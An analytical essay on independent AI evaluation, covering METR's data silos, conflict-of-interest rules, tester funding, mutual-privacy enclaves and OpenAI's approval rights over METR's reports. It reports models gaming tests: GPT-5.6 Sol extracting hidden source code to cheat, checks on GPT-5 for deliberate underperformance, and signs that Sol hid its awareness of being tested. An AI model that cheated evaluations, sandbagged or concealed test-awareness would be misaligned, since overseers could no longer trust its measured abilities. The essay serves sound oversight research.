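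The division of labour between developer and evaluator is less convincing. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer, including multifactor authentication and tools that prevent data loss, and make training and most other procedures a joint responsibility. Yet both of METR's incidents began with its own mistakes, one on a researcher's server and the other in METR's database. A developer could have limited spending on the stolen key, but it couldn't easily have known that METR had filed some transcripts in the wrong place. Assessing an evaluator's security before granting access, which the proposal makes a joint responsibility, would address this better, though METR's certification shows that such an assessment can miss a lot.

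Some of the proposals go further than METR's policy. One is a no-export environment, in which testers work inside a secure system and cannot take data out. If METR had tested its sensitive models only in such systems, the models' outputs would never have reached its database. But if the developer ran the system, it might be able to watch the testers, who would have to work without some of their own tools. Hurel and colleagues also propose contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. This protects the developer's secrets but would prevent anyone from checking a disputed result against the transcripts.

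### Whose secrets the barriers protect

The seven risks do not include pressure from a developer to soften a finding. METR's confidentiality controls likewise protect Alder's secrets from its competitors but do little to keep Alder from influencing METR. They support METR's independence mainly indirectly. If METR wanted to recuse a researcher whose husband worked at Alder, it could enforce the decision with the software that hides transcripts from everyone outside the team. METR has separate rules on conflicts of interest, and it takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them.

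Developers' secrecy also limits what METR can tell the public. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators like METR have to justify each piece of information before publishing it.

The same desire to be trusted with secrets can affect what a tester is willing to say. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had signed an agreement with OpenAI that included a promise not to disparage the company. She wrote that this probably affected her somewhat, because she wanted to be known for keeping such agreements so that developers could trust her with confidential information. She still assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. Her account suggests that a tester may hold back even when no developer has asked it to.

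### Does siloing weaken internal criticism?

If only four people may read a model's outputs, nobody else can catch their mistakes in interpreting them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on that interpretation. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

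A colleague outside the team could have argued about which of these rules was best without seeing any transcripts, but would have needed the transcript of an ambiguous attempt to check whether the team had correctly labelled it as cheating. METR published all three figures and warned that none was a robust measurement, so readers could at least see how much the choice of rule mattered.

METR had more freedom with its 2025 study of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers, which found that the tools slowed them down. METR (2025) describes a long discussion about whether the main chart should emphasise the slowdown or the programmers' mistaken belief that they had become faster. METR worried that its own views about AI, which it said are surely often wrong, might distort the presentation. It also credited its independence with letting it share important results without intellectual-property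 constraints. An evaluation under an NDA has such constraints, and fewer colleagues can point out a distortion.

A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose that each person who reads the transcripts has a 1% chance of leaking something and a 20% chance of noticing a particular mistake, independently of the others. With *n* readers, the chances that at least one person leaks and that at least one notices the mistake are

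1 − 0.99ⁿ and 1 − 0.8ⁿ

With five readers, the chance of a leak is about 5% and the chance of catching the mistake is 67%. With ten, they are 10% and 89%. With thirty, roughly the size of METR's technical staff, the mistake is almost certain to be caught, but the chance of a leak reaches 26%. The inputs are invented, but with any similar inputs the first few extra readers bring most of the benefit. People who designed a test together also tend to overlook the same things, so the formula probably understates the value of a reader from outside the team. METR could therefore get much of the benefit by admitting one or two colleagues to the silo solely to criticise the work. Its policy would allow this if METR counted them as directly involved, and it may already do this.

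METR does not seem to have answered this objection directly. The February policy does not discuss it, and METR's *Updates* page lists no post on the subject up to early November 2026. The closest METR comes to a reply is its aim to keep tight barriers around sensitive data while making work with other data easy. More of the staff can see the tasks, methods and analysis code, so colleagues can find faults in a test before anyone runs it on a secret model.

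That helps less when the evidence is documents. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave non-public material to a small METR team, and the team could discuss it with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Some of the people best placed to challenge the team's reading of it therefore worked for the company under review.

Colleagues can check some findings once a model is public, because any METR researcher can then run it. METR has tested DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also gave METR the raw reasoning and a version with its guardrails removed. A colleague who repeats the test on the public model doesn't have access to either.

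## Apollo Research, SecureBio and the AEF-1 standard: rules on testers' conflicts of interest

A silo like METR's limits how many people see a model's results but doesn't determine who they should be. If one of the four researchers inside it owns shares in the developer, the developer's secrets are just as safe, but readers have less reason to trust the findings. Testing organisations have separate rules for this problem, some covering the organisation's income and others its staff's private interests.

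### The AEF-1 standard

In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that evaluators have no uniform rules for such work.

One candidate is AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages for judging whether a particular evaluation was independent. Version 1 dates from December 2025 and comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the forum, including METR, the think tank RAND and two non-profits, Transluce and SecureBio. It also records that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, is not among the founders.

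Conrad Stosz, AEF-1's first author, chairs the Forum and works at Transluce. He was previously acting director of the US government's AI testing institute, according to *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce's invitation to the Forum's launch. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio among AEF-1's co-authors. People in such jobs know what developers tend to refuse, but they have a reason to avoid rules that their own employers would not meet.

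The standard has five parts, covering access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, has described how it meets each of them.

Testers must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard. They also need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat their tests. SecureBio asks for a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, and another without safety filters or safety training. If the first refuses to help with a virus and the second gives correct instructions, the public is protected only while the safeguards hold. When SecureBio thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it says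 so in its public report.

AEF-1 is stricter about control than about other ties. Section 2.2 requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. The evaluator also fills in a checklist about particular ties, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Under this wording, a tester who owns shares in a developer could help evaluate its model if the report disclosed the shares, whereas Apollo's policy would remove that tester.

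AEF-1 also gives the evaluator control over an assessment's scope, its methods and how its results are presented. SecureBio lets a developer read its report before publication and point out confidential business information, but the developer may not remove a result because it is unfavourable. For transparency, SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings it used, and which model versions it could access and when.

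SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm. It identifies such material using a list called the BioTIER refusal set, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. If it redacts anything, it says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

### Ties that the checklist misses

Suppose a tester left Alder last month, gave his Alder shares to his sister, and now has an offer to return at four times his salary. He does not work for Alder, so he can truthfully answer "no" to the checklist's question about employment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives a similar hypothetical example and argues that the checklist's specific prompts would catch none of the conflicts in that example.

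The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should catch them, but only if the tester recognises the conflict and decides it is relevant. A checklist is meant to avoid relying on that judgement. A person who is sure of their own fairness may sincerely think a job offer is irrelevant.

Bak-Coleman also gives real examples. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was, correctly, "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures section of METR's own assessment for the talks, so METR seems to have told readers about the tie although the checklist did not prompt it to. In another case, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

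None of these examples proves that a tie changed a finding. Such proof would be hard to obtain, because nobody knows what an evaluator without the tie would have written about the same model. This is why other fields usually require disclosure without waiting for evidence of bias. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before an author submitted a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period with little disruption. Many testers would have to list a former employer, since people often move between developers and testing organisations, but the rule would not stop any of them from working.

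Money from a developer's competitor gives a tester a reason to judge that developer's models too harshly. Section 2.2 covers only control by the developer whose model is being tested, so a firm controlled by OpenAI could test Anthropic's models without breaching it, although the firm would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an AI research company that Anthropic invested in in April 2025. In November 2026, Goodfire became an embedded assessor for OpenAI, which means it works inside OpenAI. An investment is not the same as control, and the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a reader of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

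A rule from medicine offers a compromise between disclosure and full recusal. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panellist with a tie to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. The rule also covers ties to the makers of competing products. In AI testing, a former Alder engineer could explain how Alder's models use tools, while colleagues decide whether the model passed. The team would keep the engineer's knowledge, which it would lose under full recusal. But the engineer could still persuade the others, and an evaluation involves hundreds of small choices that nobody votes on.

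### Who pays the tester

Apollo, SecureBio and METR all want developers' money to have no influence on their findings, but they have chosen different ways to achieve this.

| | Apollo | SecureBio | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by developers | generally market rates | costs, for some work | none |
| Other support | no side grants or investments from organisations it tests | funding, or its absence, disclosed in every public report | free model use accepted; no donations from frontier companies' staff |
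| Staff with conflicts | recused if they have a financial interest | potential conflicts disclosed | conflicts reduced where possible, otherwise disclosed |

Apollo Research and SecureBio both refuse any payment that depends on the results. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo says it wants testing to resemble larger, established industries, in which evaluators are fairly paid. It describes charging developers as a temporary arrangement until other mechanisms become promising.

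There is a good case for developers paying for tests of their models. Testing frontier models takes skilled people whom developers also want to hire, and a tester that can't pay them will lose them. Donations have covered some of the cost, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes them as unpredictable and too small to support a large testing sector. It also seems fair that a company that profits from a risky product should pay for its inspection.

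Against this, the pull of repeat business remains even if every contract pays a fixed fee. Suppose that after each evaluation, Alder hires the testing firm Birch again with probability *r*. The expected number of further evaluations is then

*r* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 90%, Birch can expect nine more contracts. If a harsh report permanently lowers *r* to 80%, Birch can expect only four. Birch would lose five expected contracts even though no contract linked its pay to the result, so a ban on contingent pay doesn't remove this incentive.

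Defenders of paid testing can reply that companies have paid their own financial auditors for a century, and most audits are useful. In the best-known failure, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 from auditing the energy company Enron, which collapsed the next year, and $27 million from other work for it. Apollo's ban on side grants and investments is aimed at this kind of extra dependence. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, similarly argues that evaluators who work inside developers should have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies.

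The comparison with auditors is weaker in one respect, because an accounting firm has thousands of possible clients and can withstand losing one, but an evaluator has only a few frontier developers to work for. With five clients of equal size, Birch would lose a fifth of its income if Alder left, and more if the other four sided with Alder.

SecureBio's approach of charging only its costs reduces the incentive somewhat, because it has no profit to lose if a client leaves. But those costs include salaries, so losing a client could still mean losing jobs. SecureBio discloses in each public report whether it accepted funding, so readers can at least compare its paid and unpaid work.

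METR avoids fees and relies mainly on donations, though it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Employees who own shares in a developer can have a large personal stake in what METR publishes. METR regards its independent funding as crucial to choosing the most promising research and keeping it accurate.

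Donors who don't work for a developer can also have a stake in one. A philanthropist who owns 1% of Alder has much more to lose from a bad report than a junior Alder engineer, but a ban on employees' donations doesn't cover the philanthropist. Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for letting donors' interests in AI companies go undisclosed. An evaluator could ask large donors to declare such holdings, though a donor to a pooled charitable fund may be several steps away from the evaluator.

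METR also depends on developers for access and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for a model's use. The theft of its credits in March 2026 showed how large these gifts of tokens can be. The formula for repeat contracts applies to METR unchanged. If a harsh report makes Alder less likely to grant access next time, METR loses future evaluations just as Birch would, even though it never charged Alder.

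Adan and colleagues treat free credits and grants differently for this reason. In their scheme, a grant gives an evaluator control of its resources for as long as the funding lasts, but a provider's credits give it only partial control. They applied the scheme to twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's approval. AEF-1 does not cover that ability, so an evaluation can meet every condition of the standard even if the developer never allows another.

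### A pooled fund

With a common fund, a tester's income would not depend on the goodwill of any one client. Tech Policy Press published a proposal in 2025 under which frontier companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money. If the fund chose and paid Birch, Alder could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding the next fee. Investment banks paid for independent research in a similar way under their 2003 settlement.

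However, a fund can also leave a tester dependent on a single source of income. Birch might have five clients now and could survive losing one. If a single fund replaced them all, and the companies that paid into it also ran it, one decision could end Birch's income. Those companies might all prefer a tester that doesn't delay launches.

The design of the fund therefore matters more than the pooling of contributions. A fixed formula could set each company's contribution, so that no company could threaten to reduce its share. People outside the industry could choose the testers and fund them for several years at a time. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter supports the general aim, though not this plan. It calls for funding mechanisms that give evaluators confidence they will stay funded after unflattering findings.

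The industry has some experience of giving out research grants. The Frontier Model Forum announced the first grants from its AI Safety Fund in April 2024 and new grantees in December 2025. But paying for general research is easier than paying someone to find fault with a member's next product. A pooled fund also wouldn't change who gets access to models. Unless developers also gave up the right to choose who tests their models, Birch could have a guaranteed income and no model to test.

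### Questions the developer cannot train on

SecureBio takes precautions to keep test questions out of developers' training data, which rules about money do not do. It keeps a holdout set for each evaluation, shares it with nobody outside the organization, and regularly checks for a gap between a model's performance on those tasks and on the rest.

It also puts canary strings in its tests. These are unique runs of characters that should appear nowhere else, so if a model can complete one, a document containing it was probably in the training data. This method can't detect questions that were copied without the string.

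SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions or other scoring information for its private tests. A company that obtained a question about growing a virus might still need a specialist to work out the correct answer before it could train a model to give it. SecureBio also reports only overall scores, not passes and failures on each task, so developers can't tell from the results which tasks to train on.

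They also can't tell which answers to make safe. If a model gave dangerous help on eight of the 100 tasks, Alder would learn from the score how often its safeguards failed, but not on which tasks. SecureBio could describe the type of failure in general terms, much as Google's red teamers give high-level findings to its model team.

### Mutual privacy

Alder receives even the holdout questions if the model runs on its computers, so SecureBio relies partly on contracts that forbid firms from training on any part of its tests. SecureBio says its procedures would withstand harmful misuse even if a firm broke those terms, and it reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation when the protections are inadequate.

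Alder could instead give SecureBio a copy of the model to run in private. This would protect SecureBio's questions, but Alder would hand over its most valuable secret. So with ordinary methods, one side has to trust the other.

Mutual privacy means that Alder doesn't have to share its model with SecureBio, or SecureBio its questions with Alder. One way to achieve it is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Alder and SecureBio first agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. The enclave then produces a cryptographic proof that it is running exactly that program. Once both have checked the proof, Alder sends in the encrypted model and SecureBio sends in the encrypted questions. The program decrypts them inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only what the two agreed on, such as an overall score.

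Developers and testers have begun to run evaluations with such guarantees. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind employees, who write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, where a question may reveal a weakness that an agency knows about. Without secrecy, the tester may be unable to run such tests at all.

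MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks, has a simpler defence for its AILuminate safety test. It keeps reserve prompts that can replace those in use, so any questions a developer records one year will be less useful the next.

Mutual privacy is a drawback when scores need interpretation. METR could identify GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating only because it could read what the model had done. An enclave that released only a score would have hidden the cheating. The two sides could agree to release the transcripts to the tester alone, but Alder might object that long transcripts reveal how its model works. An enclave also does nothing about a tester's private interests. A tester who hopes for a job at Alder can submit easy questions, and the program will still score the model's answers accurately.

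### Who checks a recusal

Suppose an Apollo tester owns shares in Alder. The tester first has to declare them. Someone at Apollo then has to decide that they count as a financial interest, take the tester off the evaluation and block the tester's access to its files. Apollo already restricts access by role and keeps logs, so an outside auditor could probably confirm that the tester had not opened a transcript. But if the tester had never declared the shares, nothing in the logs would look unusual. To find undeclared shares, the auditor would need a register of staff investments and some way to check it, such as statements from brokers.

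Recusal is also less effective for senior people. If the head of a testing firm owned the shares, the firm could keep Alder's results from that person, but the testers would still depend on the same person for pay and promotion. Apollo's published rule covers financial interests but doesn't mention a tester whose brother leads the team that trained the model, although Apollo has published only part of its internal policy.

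METR has its security tested and audited at least once a year and gets continuing advice from outside experts. Under AEF-1, by contrast, the evaluator fills in the checklist about its own conflicts of interest. SecureBio keeps a time-stamped record of changes to its published practices, which would show if it quietly weakened a rule but not if it failed to follow one.

Testers also face weaker penalties for breaking conflict-of-interest rules than for breaking confidentiality. If a tester leaks a developer's secret, the developer can end the tester's access and perhaps sue under the NDA. If a tester conceals a job offer, it mostly misleads readers, who have no contract with it. Unless a law such as Illinois's audit requirement applies, the main penalty is damage to the tester's reputation. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum accepts that conditions like those in AEF-1 still need to be codified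 and enforced.

For now, critics do much of the checking. Bak-Coleman found his cases by comparing evaluation reports with personal websites, system cards and investment announcements. This method reveals only ties that somebody has made public. He found the job talks with Anthropic because METR had disclosed them, and an organisation that did not disclose similar talks would have escaped the criticism.

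## OpenAI and METR: a developer's right to approve what is published

Critics looking for conflicts of interest must rely on what an evaluator publishes, and the developer may have a say in that. The best-documented example is METR's work with OpenAI. METR says it first evaluated an OpenAI model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and it has described some of the terms it has worked under since. OpenAI now shows METR far more than it did then, but METR's legal freedom to report its findings has not grown nearly as much.

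### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit to which OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4. The team could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts might miss. It did not test the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving some problems. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would affect OpenAI's decision to release the model. METR calls this work an informal pilot of what an audit might involve, and has since asked people not to describe it as an audit.

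By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR was publishing a full report. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR spent three weeks on the model and could read its reasoning in some of the tests. It estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster or to keep itself running without human help. It also thought the model was unlikely to be able to mislead testers strategically about its abilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) confirms that the company reviewed METR's report before publication.

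### The assurance checklist

The conclusion about misleading testers was the hardest to support, because a low score looks the same whether a model can't do a task or fails it on purpose. METR used an automated monitor to search 789 runs for signs that GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and found no clear evidence of this. But in one run the model recognised METR's task by name. A model that recognises a test could fail it deliberately. Its reasoning might not reveal this if training had taught it to leave such plans out, and only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

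METR therefore gave OpenAI an assurance checklist, a set of factual questions that METR could not settle by testing. The system card gives summarised examples of the answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | If the answer were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage GPT-5 to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | innocent-looking reasoning would prove little |
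| GPT-5 was not suddenly much better at deliberate underperformance or sabotage | its measured abilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in computing power used for training | experience with older models would be a poor guide |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance | METR's scores might be far too low |

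In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. OpenAI also reports that METR was much more confident in these conclusions than in those of earlier pre-release evaluations. A company that gives specific answers also takes some risk, since an employee or a leaked document could later contradict them.

But the answers came from the company whose model METR was judging, and small qualifications in them matter. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure. For instance, a developer might train only the model's final answers to look well behaved, and the effect might spread to its reasoning. "No known evidence" depends on how many people at OpenAI were asked. A careful reader would want the exact wording of the questions and answers.

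Much of that wording is missing from the published report. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, later listed METR's redactions, which included further details and specific language from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, six days before the release. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. That may well be true, but the redactions left readers with less of the evidence needed to check those conclusions.

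### A projection that rests on a secret

In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. METR's report opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the text. According to METR's timeline, OpenAI warned on November 12 that a bug might have affected the version under test and said METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. Two days later METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review, and METR published on November 19. With so little time, an evaluator that disputes a deletion may miss the release, when most people read about the model.

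OpenAI answered the checklist again, and METR said it had assumed the answers were true without independently verifying them. One answer concerned METR's forecast of what OpenAI's models might be able to do by April 2026. METR had to guess how long before the release OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in house, and chose 60 days. With that guess, its cautious projection was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying.

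The guess about the 60 days matters a good deal. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, or about 122 days, which was the faster of two trends METR considered. If OpenAI's internal lead was *L* days, the projection becomes roughly

13.4 × 2^((*L* − 60)/122) hours

With a lead of 130 days, METR's upper bound reaches 20 hours. METR chose its figure before OpenAI gave it any information on the subject. OpenAI later supplied confidential information that made METR more confident in the upper bound, but the published table records only that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on this point as well as the information from OpenAI, which METR itself has to take on trust.

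### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, with the same note about approval by OpenAI's communications and legal team. For this evaluation, METR received:

- the final model, and a "railfree" version without its safeguards
- the model's raw reasoning
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims

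This is much more than the GPT-4 team had, yet METR could not measure Sol's abilities. Its estimate of the time horizon was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The same choice had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found cheating in 14 of the 385 runs it checked, and counting those runs as successes raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. That is an increase by a factor of 1.4, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

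Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and more than 3,000 when you wear boots. METR also suspected that its own prompts and task wording might have influenced how often the model cheated.

METR nevertheless wrote that benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, together with the long-term trend in AI abilities, led it to believe that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. From this it inferred that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. METR's own data fit both an unremarkable model and an extraordinary one, and OpenAI's scores helped it decide between them.

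This inference has some support. Anyone can check a score on a public benchmark once the model is available, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by giving METR a false one. METR had also established the long-term trend itself. But OpenAI chose which scores to share, and METR's summary does not list them. METR's conclusion is also weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI rates Sol below "High" for self-improvement, a lower threshold than Critical, while METR takes no position in its summary on whether Sol reached High.

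The summary also contains some praise for OpenAI. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. Transformer sees a possible complication in Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being tested much less often than its predecessor. OpenAI itself cautioned that a model might do this because it had learned not to express such thoughts. METR similarly warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, and that an ordinary pre-release evaluation could not settle the matter. These caveats suggest that METR was not simply writing to please OpenAI, but a reader who knows that OpenAI's communications staff had to approve the praise may reasonably give it less weight.

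### An informal understanding and a legal right

In a footnote to the Sol summary, METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the text for confidential information and intellectual property, but that the conclusions about safety or risk would not need OpenAI's approval. METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. The footnote also says that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Anthropic has a similar veto when METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

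Going by METR's account, OpenAI kept to the understanding. OpenAI's legal right to approve publication would matter if relations worsened, or if METR found something that threatened an expensive launch. By then, the people who made the understanding might have left OpenAI, and their successors could rely on the contract instead.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with testers on the day METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. Under one excerpt, a tester may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Confidential information includes the agreement's terms and the outputs of any model or model version that the public can't use on the planned publication date. Another excerpt lets researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval, and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.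 OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and does not say which testers signed which terms. METR says it can freely publish anything that depends only on public information, which fits the second excerpt better.

If METR's terms resemble that excerpt, OpenAI's power over a conclusion about Sol depends on what the conclusion rests on and when METR wants to publish it:

| Basis of the conclusion | Before Sol's public release | After Sol's public release |
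|---|---|---|
| Tests of the final model | OpenAI can block it | METR can publish it |
| Tests of the version without safeguards | OpenAI can block it | OpenAI can still block it |
| Raw reasoning | OpenAI can block it | OpenAI can still block it |
| Questionnaire answers and private scores | OpenAI can block it | OpenAI can still block it, unless the information becomes public |

According to Transformer, OpenAI had not yet deployed Sol when METR's summary appeared, so the company could probably have blocked most of it. For tests of the final model, a block before release only delays publication. After release, OpenAI can still block only the evidence that outsiders can't gather for themselves, but obtaining that evidence is the main reason to give an evaluator special access.

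OpenAI also describes the purpose of its review more broadly than METR does, saying that it checks for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. An accuracy check can help an evaluator, since only the developer may know that a bug has affected the version under test. But the two can disagree about what is accurate. If METR had put the 270-hour estimate in a headline, OpenAI could have called it misleading, and METR could have replied that readers should know how badly the measurement had failed. The communications staff involved in the review may only be coordinating the timing of announcements, but their job is to look after the company's reputation, and lawyers and engineers could look for trade secrets without them.

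A veto can reduce the value of a favourable report even if the developer never uses it. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that an evaluator will reach an alarming conclusion, and that the developer would block such a conclusion with probability *b*. The evaluator publishes the rest of its report either way. If the report contains nothing alarming, the chance that it originally did is

0.1*b* / (0.1*b* + 0.9)

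If *b* is zero, the chance is zero, and the report is as reassuring as it looks. If *b* is 50%, the chance is about 5%. If the developer would always block bad news, the chance is still 10%, and readers have learned nothing from its absence. Readers therefore depend heavily on METR's statement that it changed no conclusions. OpenAI could perhaps stop METR from explaining what OpenAI had blocked, but METR could leave that statement out of its next report, and attentive readers would notice.

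### Why METR does not call it oversight

METR writes that because OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions, the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or rely on METR for accountability. It uses the same words about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI says that one aim of inviting outside experts is to "foster trust" in the depth of its evaluations. Readers who see METR's name in a system card but don't read the footnote may trust those evaluations more than METR thinks they should.

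Besides the veto, the timing of METR's access is an obstacle to oversight. METR noted that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access. OpenAI includes this point in its system card. The risks METR studies can arise before a public release, while a developer uses a model internally or if someone steals it. An overseer would need access earlier in development and some power to make the developer respond.

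METR supports the arrangement anyway, as a way to work out how third-party evaluation should function without the friction of formal oversight. The progress since GPT-4 somewhat supports this argument. OpenAI might never have shared raw reasoning, or answered a checklist, if METR had first demanded an unrestricted right to publish. But developers may get used to evaluators without that right and see no reason to grant it later.

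### The case for review, and an objection

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the developers' reasons for confidentiality. The Forum recommends that assessors receive only the information they need, sign confidentiality agreements, and show that they can handle sensitive material before receiving it. It wants to protect intellectual property such as training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help someone get around them.

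The Forum does not discuss whether a developer should approve publications, but its reasons support some kind of review by the developer. A developer is much more likely than an evaluator to notice that a harmless-looking passage of raw reasoning reveals how the model was trained. METR agrees that it is very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures of this kind.

These reasons justify removing a trade secret, but they don't obviously justify blocking a conclusion. The Forum itself lists independent judgement among the features of an effective assessment. It also wants outside reviewers to catch safety arguments that cherry-pick supportive data and dismiss contradictory findings. A developer that can veto conclusions could introduce the same fault into the reviewer's report, and readers would have no way to detect it.

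*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR staff member first published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, objects to the restrictions from an evaluator's perspective. It draws on a 2026 project about the risk of losing control of AI, for which METR questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Because METR had to justify each disclosure in advance, it had to work out the structure of its argument first and then write questions whose relevance was immediately obvious.

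This let METR ask about dangers it already had in mind, such as whether a model could think in a form that humans can't read, but METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on whatever looked odd. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the essay's author compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked. The assurance checklist has the same weakness, because OpenAI can answer every question truthfully and still leave out a danger METR didn't think to ask about.

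Redaction also delayed discussion. For months only a small group at METR could see all the material. When the group could talk to more colleagues, new considerations came up immediately, some of which might have led to better questions if they had come up earlier.

A developer can reply that a detailed account of its training process is among the most valuable things it owns, and that it can't take the account back after sharing it for one purpose. The essay accepts much of this. Its author thinks full openness would require wiping out companies' intellectual property, and expects a more limited system built on third-party auditing.

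A narrower right of review, like SecureBio's rule that a developer may not remove a result for being unfavourable, would address some of the objections. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have had the checklist's exact wording removed from the GPT-5 report, but it could not have stopped METR from reporting that the answers left METR worried. Hard cases would remain, because a conclusion can itself reveal a secret. If METR wrote that OpenAI's confidential information had made it raise its forecast sharply, rivals and investors would learn something valuable about OpenAI's unreleased models, even if METR published none of the evidence.

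## Anthropic's risk reports: an outside reviewer reads what the public cannot

METR's work for OpenAI has mostly been testing models. For Anthropic, it has also reviewed the company's risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removes passages it considers too sensitive before publishing the reports. METR reads the full text, often along with evidence that Anthropic left out of the report, and then says publicly whether it agrees with the conclusion and whether the removed passages matter.

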